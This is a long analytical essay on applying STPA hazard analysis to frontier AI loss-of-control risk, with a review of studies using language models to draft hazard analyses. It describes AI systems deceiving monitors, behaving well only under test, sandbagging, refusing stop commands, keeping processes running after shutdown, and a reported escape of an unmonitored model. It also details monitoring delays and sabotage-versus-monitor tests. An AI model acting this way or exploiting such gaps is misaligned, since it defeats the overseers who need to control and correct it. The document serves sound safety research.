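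A threshold helps only with a danger that somebody has already thought of. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed an AI company's internal use of a model. He objected that the companies' frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic way of finding hazards. If that is right, a company could pass every test it has set and still have no test for an important hazard, much as the Mars lander's engineers had no requirement about false signals.

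### What the companies' frameworks contain

The objection still largely holds for OpenAI. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI says it has "structured processes" for identifying risks and developing scenarios. It draws on its own research and on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments. But the framework's chapter on risk assessment does not name a method or give steps that an outsider could check.

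What it does give is four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For loss of control, OpenAI sets three tiers:

1. The model completes complex tasks less well than an expert, and deceives people only in narrow tests that prompt it to.
2. The model works at about the level of an expert and can reliably evade detection, even when a monitor reads its written reasoning.
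3. The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control.

OpenAI calls most of this exploratory. The tiers also describe only the model, so a company could stay in the lowest tier even if nobody read the monitor's alerts.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful outside check on Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It draws on both companies' frameworks, as well as OpenAI's. The paper mainly examines who is responsible for what, not how the companies find hazards, but it concludes that current approaches barely address dangers arising from interactions between people, policies and software.

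Published documents are not enough to establish what a company does in private. There is also a case for relying less on lists of hazards, because a good isolated test environment ("sandbox") can contain a hazard that nobody foresaw. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described layers of protection for each stage of a model's life, including sandboxes during research and close monitoring during internal use.

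### Loss of control as a broken constraint

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a definition based on STAMP, in which people have lost control of a system when its behaviour violates its safety constraints.

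This definition is broader because it includes small and temporary lapses, so the delivery drone that came within 0.25 metres of a tree was briefly out of control. It is also narrower, because control is lost only once a constraint is broken. If nobody could shut a model down but it had not yet broken a constraint, the EU would presumably call that loss of control, while Barrett and colleagues would say that control had degraded but had not yet been lost.

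The two definitions also differ when a model disobeys. In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, an AI refuses a command because obeying it would put the system in a hazardous state. People can no longer direct the AI, but the safety constraint still holds. An analyst who wants people to keep the final say would have to add a separate constraint, such as "the AI must always obey a command to stop".

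#### The control loop and its causes

Barrett and colleagues use the simplest possible control structure. A human controller, such as an employee of the company running the AI, oversees a system that contains it. The controller can change the AI's instructions, replace or retrain it, add restrictions or shut it down, and learns what it is doing from monitoring. For each part of this loop, they ask how an advanced AI could cause control to fail:

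| Part of the loop | Examples of causes |
|---|---|
| How the controller decides | Nobody has set a suitable constraint; people relax the rules after a quiet period; the AI acts faster than people can respond |
| What the controller takes to be true | The AI has learned a different goal from the intended one; it behaves well only in tests; people misjudge how capable it is |
| The system containing the AI | The AI obeys only the commands that suit its own goals |
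| Commands and feedback | Feedback is late or false; the AI treats a real command as coming from an impostor |

Most of these ideas were already familiar in AI safety. Barrett and colleagues' contribution is to link each one to a place in the control loop. A safety engineer can then trace a broken constraint back to a trait of the AI, such as deception, and a policymaker concerned about deception can see which controls it might defeat.

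The most useful entries are about people. In one, everyone knows that the AI should be switched off, but nobody gives the order because the company earns too much from it or a vital service relies on it too heavily. A test of the model's capabilities would not reveal this problem, because the failure to give the order has nothing to do with what the model can do.

The table was tried on an invented intelligence agency whose AI reads suspects' chats and flags bomb threats. The loss to be prevented is a bomb exploding in a crowded place. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged chats, and compare the AI's flags with threats they learn about from other sources. The unsafe control actions include leaving an inadequate AI in service, withdrawing it too late, and putting it back before it is fit for use.

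Barrett and colleagues found the table straightforward to apply, but they did not compare it with another method or claim it was the best. They also restricted it to AI systems already in operation. It leaves out development, company managers and regulators, groups of interacting AI agents, and AI that modifies its own training, which together cover much of what people fear about frontier AI.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

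Carlucci and colleagues studied an AI agent that writes code for the company that built it, which is one of the settings where loss of control looks most plausible. Such an agent may be able to change the company's infrastructure, and perhaps the systems that train and test it. Sean Fillingham worked on both this analysis and the one by Barrett and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.

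Under their definition of loss of control, people keep control only if they can constrain, check, reverse or stop the AI's changes *in time* to prevent serious harm, so a stop button that works only after the damage is done does not count.

They reconstructed a generic company from public documents and gave it a realistic set of safeguards. AI monitors read much of the agents' activity, a small team examines some of the flagged cases, people review code before it is merged into the shared codebase, and some agents run in sandboxes. They then asked what could still go wrong.

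All six of their losses are losses to the company: its intellectual property, ethical standards, reputation, revenue, legal standing and control over its own infrastructure and code. They treat society as a separate, higher-level system to keep the boundary of the analysis clear, but this choice obscures harm to outsiders. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Under the six losses, the harm to Hugging Face would count only as damage to OpenAI's reputation or legal standing.

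#### Eight hazards, and the choice of H-4

They identify eight hazards:

| Hazard | Losses linked (of 6) |
|---|---|
| H-1: The AI has more permissions than its task requires | 5 |
| H-2: AI output enters the company's systems without effective independent checks | 5 |
| H-3: Only automated filters decide which monitoring data people see | 5 |
| H-4: Safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy | 6 |
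| H-5: The AI works on a problem beyond what anyone has validated it for | 4 |
| H-6: The AI acts faster than overseers can detect and intervene | 5 |
| H-7: The AI influences the tests, tools or data used to judge it | 4 |
| H-8: The company depends on the AI in ways that prevent a safe shutdown | 3 |

Carlucci and colleagues follow H-4 through the rest of the method, saying only that it illustrates STPA's usefulness. It is a sensible choice, since it is the only hazard linked to all six losses and the one that capability thresholds are meant to prevent. They derive three constraints from it:

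- **SC-4a:** Safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy.
- **SC-4b:** If they do not, the company must detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or limit what the model may do.
- **SC-4c:** If losses have occurred, the company must halt the model, audit and repair what it did, and validate the safeguards before restarting it.

#### Commands that come too late

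The control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself, which acts on the codebase. Between them they have seven control actions, and these are some of the ways they could be unsafe:

| Controller | Control action | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security team | Stop the agent | Too late, after it has produced harmful output |
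| Safety and security team | Replace the agent's output with a trusted model's | Not done when the output is harmful |
| Software engineer | Reduce the agent's permissions | Not done when they exceed the task |
| AI agent | Write code | Continues after the engineer has cancelled the task |
| AI agent | Run system commands | The commands go beyond the task |

Carlucci and colleagues highlight two causes of the late stop command. The team may know that it should act but have to wait for approval, or the warning may sit in a queue before it reaches the team.

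Public figures suggest that waiting for human review adds more delay than carrying out a stop instruction. OpenAI reported in early 2026 that people reviewed flagged activity about 30 minutes after an interaction ended. In November, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. These figures describe different activities, but if both applied to one agent taking an action every ten seconds, it would take about 180 actions while waiting for review and only three or four while being stopped. If the interaction lasted eight hours, a harmful action at the start would go unseen for eight and a half hours, and the interaction would have ended before anyone could intervene.

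A faster stop command would therefore achieve little without faster detection. OpenAI seems to have recognised this for at least one hazard. 日本時事新聞 also reports that training takes place without internet access, and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

#### What STPA added

Carlucci and colleagues used two other methods alongside STPA. STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) looks for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback in a written description of how a system should run. FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method) looks for ways that ordinary variations in work can combine to cause a bad outcome even when nothing fails.

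The STECA analysis showed that the companies' documents describe monitoring in some detail but are vague about authority. They give a senior safety officer the power to allow internal use of a model before a full audit, but do not name anyone with the power to pause or restrict a model afterwards. The FRAM analysis showed several ways in which good safeguards could decay. For example, a company might replace its model overnight while the monitor was still tuned to the old one, which would immediately create H-4. Reviewers might also read the agent's explanation of its code first, then merely confirm that the code matched it.

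All three methods identified slow monitoring as a problem. STPA's most distinctive results concern correctly given commands that don't work. The agent may have started other processes that keep running after it stops, or it may still hold an old credential after an engineer reduces its permissions. An automated system may already have picked up the agent's harmful code. Carlucci and colleagues give these results less attention than the delays, but the results are probably more useful to a developer because engineers can test for each failure directly.

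Testing the model alone would miss most of these problems, so the analysis supports adding STPA to model testing. It does not show that STPA is better than fault trees, FMEA or HAZOP, because Carlucci and colleagues ruled out these older methods on theoretical grounds without trying them.

They also decline to rank their findings because they have no data on how often each problem occurs. OpenAI does estimate the probability and severity of loss of control, so a developer that ran the same analysis internally would soon face the dispute over probabilities.

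### From a loss to a deployment decision

Carlucci and colleagues' STPA has a gap where H-4 is concerned. Stopping an agent too late can let the hazard do harm, but it does not cause the safeguards to be wrong for the model. That happens earlier, when somebody decides to deploy the model with those safeguards, and the STPA's control structure does not include that person. Their STECA does, and Barrett and colleagues supply a cause. Joining these pieces gives most of a trace from a loss to a deployment decision. Neither analysis contains the links marked "added":

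| Link | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | L-6: People lose control of the company's infrastructure or code | Carlucci and colleagues |
| Hazard | H-4: Safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities | Carlucci and colleagues |
| Unsafe decision | The safety officer allows internal use before a full audit, when the model can hide sabotage from the monitor | Decision: Carlucci and colleagues; context added |
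| Flawed process model | The officer underestimates the model | Barrett and colleagues |
| Late feedback | Test results come from an earlier version with fewer tools, and tests of the current version are unfinished | Added |
| Constraint | SC-4a: Safeguards must always match or exceed the model's capabilities | Carlucci and colleagues |
| Narrower constraint | The officer must not allow use of any version until the company has tested that version, with the tools it will have, against the monitor | Added |
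| Test | Instruct the model to sabotage code without the monitor noticing, and count its successes | Existing type of test; link to H-4 added |
| Threshold | The model succeeds in fewer than 1 percent of attempts, with 95 percent confidence | Added; invented figures |
| Decision | If the model fails, strengthen the monitor or restrict the model (SC-4b); do not deploy it while the remaining risk is unacceptable | Carlucci and colleagues; OpenAI; link to this test added |

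The test measures the model and the monitor together, because H-4 is a mismatch between them. If the company switched to a cheaper monitor, the safeguards could become inadequate even though the model's capabilities had not changed and the model had not crossed any capability threshold. By following the trace, the company would see that it needed to repeat the test.

Companies already have some of these pieces. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes OpenAI's plan to publish reports on both capabilities and safeguards and use them in deployment decisions. The trace also specifies who must compare the reports, for which version, and before which decision.

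Feedback is the least documented link in the public record. Carlucci and colleagues found no published description of the feedback that reaches whoever decides to scale up a model, deploy it before an audit or pause it, though they acknowledge that companies may have such feedback without publishing it. Their analysis also left out OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a chapter on who is responsible for managing risk.

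Meeting the threshold takes about 300 attempts in a row without a single success, a long run like the delivery drone's test flights. Even then, the model might do better with different tools or instructions, or it might have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a pass cannot prove that the safeguards are good enough.

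A finished trace could support a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI says it already records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning. For H-4, those conditions would include a new model version, new tools and a weaker monitor.

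#### The summer of 2026

Events at OpenAI show that a company can follow much of this trace without a published STPA. In August, a coming model called Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out its reaching the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI then paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that further tests showed the model met the threshold and required stronger safeguards.

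This closely resembles SC-4b. OpenAI detected a possible mismatch, restricted the work and strengthened its safeguards, using capability tests and a threshold. The episode suggests that H-4 is a real hazard, but also that a company can recognise it without STPA.

The Hugging Face breach makes a better case for STPA. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. Changing the capability threshold would not have added that monitoring. An analyst drawing a control structure has to ask what feedback each controller receives, so they would have had good reason to notice that there was none.

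However, neither of the loss-of-control analyses would have prompted that question about testing, which is when the breach happened. Barrett and colleagues cover only AI in operation, and Carlucci and colleagues' STPA covers only an agent doing coding work. Testing is a difficult case for H-4 because the company cannot know which safeguards a model needs until it has run the model to find out how capable it is. One solution is to assume the worst at first. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

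### Objections specific to frontier AI

#### Models change faster than the diagram

An AI company can replace a model overnight, while an aircraft's brakes may stay the same for years. By the time analysts finish an STPA of a model, nobody might be using that model any more.

The control structure should last longer, because it shows roles and commands rather than the model's inner workings. A safety team can still stop an agent after an upgrade, but the team's understanding of what the agent can do becomes outdated, along with the scenarios based on it. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a formal review of each change, so that people look for weakened controls before an accident. In the trace above, a new version automatically requires a new test.

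But the companies change quickly too. Carlucci and colleagues presented their analysis in mid-2026, and within months OpenAI had added a new kind of monitoring and begun rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency of its safety work to the Hugging Face incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research. An outside team working from public documents will struggle to keep a diagram current at that pace. A team inside the company could do it if someone were assigned to update the diagram whenever the safeguards changed.

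#### A model may work against its controllers

A capable model might behave well only when people are watching, or give them false information, unlike brakes, which can fail but do not try to avoid being tested.

Barrett and colleagues reply that STPA was designed for systems that include people, who can also deceive their controllers. They add that a chief executive already controls an organisation that is collectively far more intelligent than any one person. They concede that an AI might deceive faster and on a much larger scale, and that controlling a superintelligent AI is a different problem from controlling a large organisation.

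The reply shows that analysts can include deception in the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues' scenarios include misleading feedback and an agent that takes evasive action just before it shuts down. But deception also makes an incomplete list of hazards less useful. Suppose a monitor has ten equally likely blind spots, and an STPA helps engineers fix nine. That removes 90 percent of the risk if accidents happen at random, but a model searching for a way past the monitor may find the tenth. Against such a model, a sandbox that restricts its actions is more useful than a longer list of things it might try.

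A stronger version of the objection is that people may be unable to control a superintelligent AI at all, in which case no control structure would be accurate. Barrett and colleagues answer that modelling the system could still help its designers realise this and decide not to build it. The trace shows how that might happen. In OpenAI's third tier, monitoring can no longer rule out that a model is evading control, so tests against the monitor could not provide the feedback that the deployment decision needs. An honest analyst would have to record that the company couldn't show it met SC-4a. But STPA doesn't guarantee that honesty, because an analyst can easily write "the company must detect the mismatch" without knowing how it could.

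#### Nobody can list the uses

An analyst can describe what a car's brakes are for, but not everything that people will ask a general-purpose model to do. Carlucci and colleagues' constraint for H-5 requires a company to define and enforce the limits of what it has validated the model for, but it is hard to see where those limits would lie for a model that writes contracts, gives medical advice and runs other software.

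STPA reduces the problem because analysts begin with losses and commands instead of uses. A company cannot list every task that its engineers will give a coding agent, but it can list the files the agent can change, the systems it can reach and the people who can stop it. Barrett and colleagues similarly offer a general table of causes that the people responsible for a particular application can apply to it.

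This analysis works best inside the company, where the developer controls the agent's tools and permissions. After release, customers may connect the model to tools the developer has never seen. Each customer would then need its own analysis, and many won't do one.

#### No known effect on a release

No published STPA of a frontier AI system is known to have changed a decision to release a model. Barrett and colleagues analysed an invented agency. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a generic company and say their findings are not claims about any particular developer. Without operational data, they could not confirm that any of the hazards they identified occurs in practice. OpenAI attributed its pauses in August to the Hugging Face breach and the tests of Astra, not to a hazard analysis.

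A study of an imaginary company could hardly have changed a real release, so the lack of such a change is not evidence that STPA fails. A developer may also have used STPA privately. Still, Rolls-Royce changed a design that had been flying for two years because of what an STPA found, and nobody has reported anything comparable from an AI company. A developer could provide similar evidence by running an STPA before its next release, then publishing which tests or safeguards it added as a result and whether any of them delayed the release.

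## Language models as hazard analysts

Doing an STPA of every release would take an AI company a lot of expert time. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) count the possible scenarios for a small system with 20 control actions. Each action can be unsafe in four ways, which gives up to 80 UCAs, and each UCA can have four types of loss scenario, which gives up to 320 scenarios. They call this growth exponential, but it is linear, with up to 16 scenarios per control action. Analysing them all is still a lot of work for a product whose model may change overnight, especially when trained facilitators are scarce. Proponents therefore hope that a language model can write the first draft and leave experts to correct it.

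Producing a long draft is easy, but showing that it includes the dangerous items is harder, and showing that an expert would notice a missing one is harder still.

### Designing safeguards for a hiking app

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, want ordinary software teams to use STPA even if nobody on the team has safety training. Their example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, helps with nearly every step:

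1. It lists 20 stakeholders, including indirect ones such as local businesses.
2. It turns what each stakeholder values into losses, 145 in all.
3. It suggests 1,159 hazards that could lead to those losses, in a few minutes and for less than two dollars.
4. It merges similar hazards, while a person decides how detailed the list should be. This leaves 50.
5. It proposes 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard that the team pursues. These may prevent the hazard, make it rarer, make it less likely to cause a loss, or limit the damage.

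People then choose among the safeguards and draw the control structure. The original app had almost no safeguards to analyse, so Hong and colleagues designed some based on the hazards.

One of the 50 hazards was that the system had no central dashboard for monitoring its performance, so they added one. They then went through the standard types of UCA for the data scientists who change the app's language model or its instructions. This showed that nothing in their monitoring plan ensured that an operator would check the dashboard regularly, or keep checking it after too many notifications. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for eliminating false alarms, and a person to check in with the operator every month.

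That second pass is the best part of the example because it revealed a problem with a safeguard recommended in the first. The first pass is weaker because it treats "no dashboard" as a hazard. That is a missing solution, and someone who starts from it will naturally conclude that the system needs a dashboard.

The team's choice of hazards also shows that a long list does little to help set priorities. They designed safeguards for poor personalisation, the missing dashboard and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. The list also included recommending trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions", which they say they would not have anticipated without the analysis. They did not pursue this hazard, although it could lead to a hiker's death.

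Hong and colleagues present this as a position paper with one worked example. They did not compare the list of 1,159 hazards with an expert's, count how many were sound, or look for missing ones. They warn that developers without safety training may rely too heavily on the model and do a superficial analysis.

### Longer lists

Language models list many more safety concerns when a program asks them about each possible combination in turn. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, Chen and Fleming (2026) had four models analyse 100 patents for engineered systems. When asked to describe every safety concern, the models gave an average of about four per patent. The average rose to about 111 when a program went through every combination of sensor, controller, actuator and type of unsafe action, and asked the model to describe each one.

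Most of that increase comes from the program, because it sets the number of entries. The program also helps prevent omissions, since a model writing freely may skip a type of UCA. But it cannot supply the context that makes a command unsafe. For the invented car, it would produce an entry for "brakes too late", and the model would still have to work out that repeated changes of class could cause the delay. Chen and Fleming did not check how many of the 111 entries were correct.

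More specific instructions can even reduce the number of correct UCAs a model gives. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for UCAs for 38 control actions in a system that manages electricity demand. They tried a plain question, a question with general advice on how to answer, and a question built around the parts of a UCA. Compared with general advice, the third question raised the proportion of correct answers by about six percentage points but produced 1.5 fewer correct UCAs per control action. A team that measures only accuracy would prefer the third question, even though it misses more UCAs.

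### Errors and omissions

The earliest tests found many errors. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of a water heater, such as whether opening the inflow valve too early could make the outgoing water exceed 90°C. They marked every word of the answers as useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. Of the answers, 64 percent contained some useful content and 59 percent contained some incorrect content. As the heater became more complex, the share of incorrect words rose from 11 to 36 percent. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that the inflow valve does not affect the temperature of the outgoing water, although incoming cold water cools the tank.

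Qi and colleagues compared ChatGPT's analyses with published expert analyses of the electricity system and of a car's automatic emergency brake. When they gave ChatGPT one brief instruction and accepted the result, it found some new unsafe control actions (UCAs) but missed some of the experts'. When they took it through the steps one at a time, it found all the experts' UCAs and more. The best results came when experts examined each answer and used it to write the next question, but this method also took the most time and skill. Because it compares experts who used ChatGPT with experts who didn't, it provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT could replace experts.

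The expert lists were also easy to match. One of the four published UCAs for the brake command is only that braking for too long or too short a time causes a hazard. It includes no context, so almost any entry about braking duration would match it.

By 2025, results were better on small tasks. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o 75 pairs of hazards and losses from Leveson and Thomas's STPA handbook and asked whether each pair should be linked. Its answers matched the handbook's on 66 pairs, or 88 percent. It identified every link in the handbook and added nine. At least one of the added links looks right, because it connects needless exposure to radiation with physical injury. The handbook is public, though, so the answers may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

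Raeisdanaei and colleagues also had GPT-4o write 50 UCAs for the handbook's aircraft brake example. Reviewers rated 39 correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. These ratings don't measure omissions, because nobody checked which UCAs GPT-4o had missed.

Chen and Fleming did measure omissions, but only for the parts of the system, which an analyst has to identify before listing any UCAs. They compared the models' lists with a reference list for each patent:

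| Method | Real components found | Entries that were correct and not duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 65.6% | 57.3% |
| Four questions, with the answers merged | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| Four questions, then up to four checks of each entry | 81.4% | 73.8% |

Asking more questions found more components but also added many bad entries to the list. Most were duplicates, such as "front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor" for the same device, rather than invented components. Checking the list removed many bad entries but also some real components. The final list still missed nearly one component in five, and the program that generates UCAs cannot cover a component that isn't on its list.

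Chen and Fleming argue that omissions should fall exponentially as the number of independent questions grows. If each question misses 34.4 percent of components, four independent questions should together miss 0.344⁴, or 1.4 percent. The models missed 7.9 percent, more than five times as many. Some components must be hard to find however the question is worded, so asking again cannot replace a second analyst who knows the system. Chen and Fleming conclude that the models still do not perform well enough for safety-critical work.

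Newer models would probably do better, but none of these figures measures whether a model finds the scenarios that matter most. Researchers would need to test that on systems with known incidents, as Thomas did with the cooling system, and make sure the model's training data did not describe those incidents.

### An STPA of the tool itself

A tool that drafts safety analyses can contribute to an accident, so analysts can apply STPA to it too. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built such a tool and applied STPA to it in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*. Cody Fleming, who has published on STPA with Leveson, worked on both this study and the one on patents, so the two are not independent.

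Their control structure has five controllers. A language model writes the analysis, and a set of automatic checks flags errors in it. A voting program compares the results of different models, an export gate decides whether a report can go out, and an engineer can overrule the gate. Two of the hazards they found led to these constraints:

| Hazard | Constraint | How the software enforces it |
|---|---|---|
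| The tool calls a language model without logging the call | The tool must record every call, with the step, the model and a reference to the content | It adds a line to a log for each call |
| The tool emails a report that has unresolved errors | The tool must not present results as final until the automatic checks have run | It blocks emails and PDFs until there are no errors, unless the engineer records a reason for overriding the block |

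In the handbook's terms, both are closer to unsafe control actions than to hazards, but they are still worth preventing. Without the log, an engineer who found an invented safety standard in a report could not trace it to the call that produced it.

The full analysis led to eight such rules for the software. The tool also gives the model 21 instructions for writing an analysis, such as covering all four types of UCA and not inventing standards. Tetteh and colleagues then tested whether models analysing the tool would arrive at the same rules and instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together matched all eight rules and 18 of the 21 instructions. A weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, matched three rules and 12 instructions.

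This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models had all 29 principles in their prompt. Several of the eight rules even specify which UCA to report. The scoring also relied on keyword patterns, so a match means only that the right words appeared somewhere in the text. The weaker pair did better with no principles in the prompt, matching an average of 4.7 of the eight rules over three runs, compared with 3.0 with all 29. Models can evidently identify some of these hazards unaided, but the score is a poor measure of how well they analysed the tool. In an earlier trial, the score seemed to rise as the principles became stricter, but Tetteh and colleagues report that this result disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled settings.

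The 21 instructions have better support. The team wrote 20 requests meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as citing a standard that doesn't exist, and scored the responses from 0 to 2. The average rose from 1.03 to 1.85 with the instructions, but a general list of principles for AI behaviour made almost no difference. Following the instructions should make an analysis more honest and better organised, but the test did not measure whether the analysis included more of the real hazards.

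The number of UCAs the tool lists is also a poor measure of the quality of its analysis. Using the same instructions on the same three systems (an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller), GPT-4o produced an average of 45 UCAs per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool itself, it considered 156 combinations of command and UCA type and marked none of them "not applicable", although it had that option. Some of these entries are probably padding, because some of the tool's commands, such as sending a report, happen once and are over, and it is hard to see how they could all go on too long or stop too soon.

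Tetteh and colleagues say the most important validation still missing is a baseline from human experts. None of their eight rules covers an engineer who approves an incomplete analysis. The nearest safeguards are instructions for the model to state that its analysis may be incomplete and to ask the engineer what it missed.

### Whether reviewers notice

Reviewers can agree when they assess a model's output. Diemert and Weber's agreement scored 0.89, where 1 is perfect, although they measured it after discussing their differences. They also found that reading ChatGPT's explanations, even wrong ones, sometimes led them to useful ideas that ChatGPT had not mentioned.

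The most worrying result is that reviewers in Raeisdanaei and colleagues' study approved loss scenarios about the wrong systems. The researchers asked GPT-4o for 50 scenarios for the aircraft brakes, but gave it a list of hazards that also included examples from other systems in the handbook. As a result, 22 of the scenarios concerned those other hazards, including one in which a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The reviewers, who were familiar with STPA, rated all 22 correct and useful, and 49 of the 50 overall.

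Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend these ratings by arguing that a loss scenario can link to a hazard without going through a UCA. That is true, but the hazard still has to belong to the system under analysis. Even some of the scenarios about aircraft have little to do with brakes, such as one in which a wing fails. Several also name only a single broken part, as in an FMEA.

These reviewers were judging whether each statement was reasonable, and it is reasonable to say that a satellite can lose communications. But if reviewers can approve a statement about a satellite in an analysis of aircraft brakes, they could easily overlook a missing scenario. None of these studies removed a known scenario from a draft to see whether reviewers would put it back.
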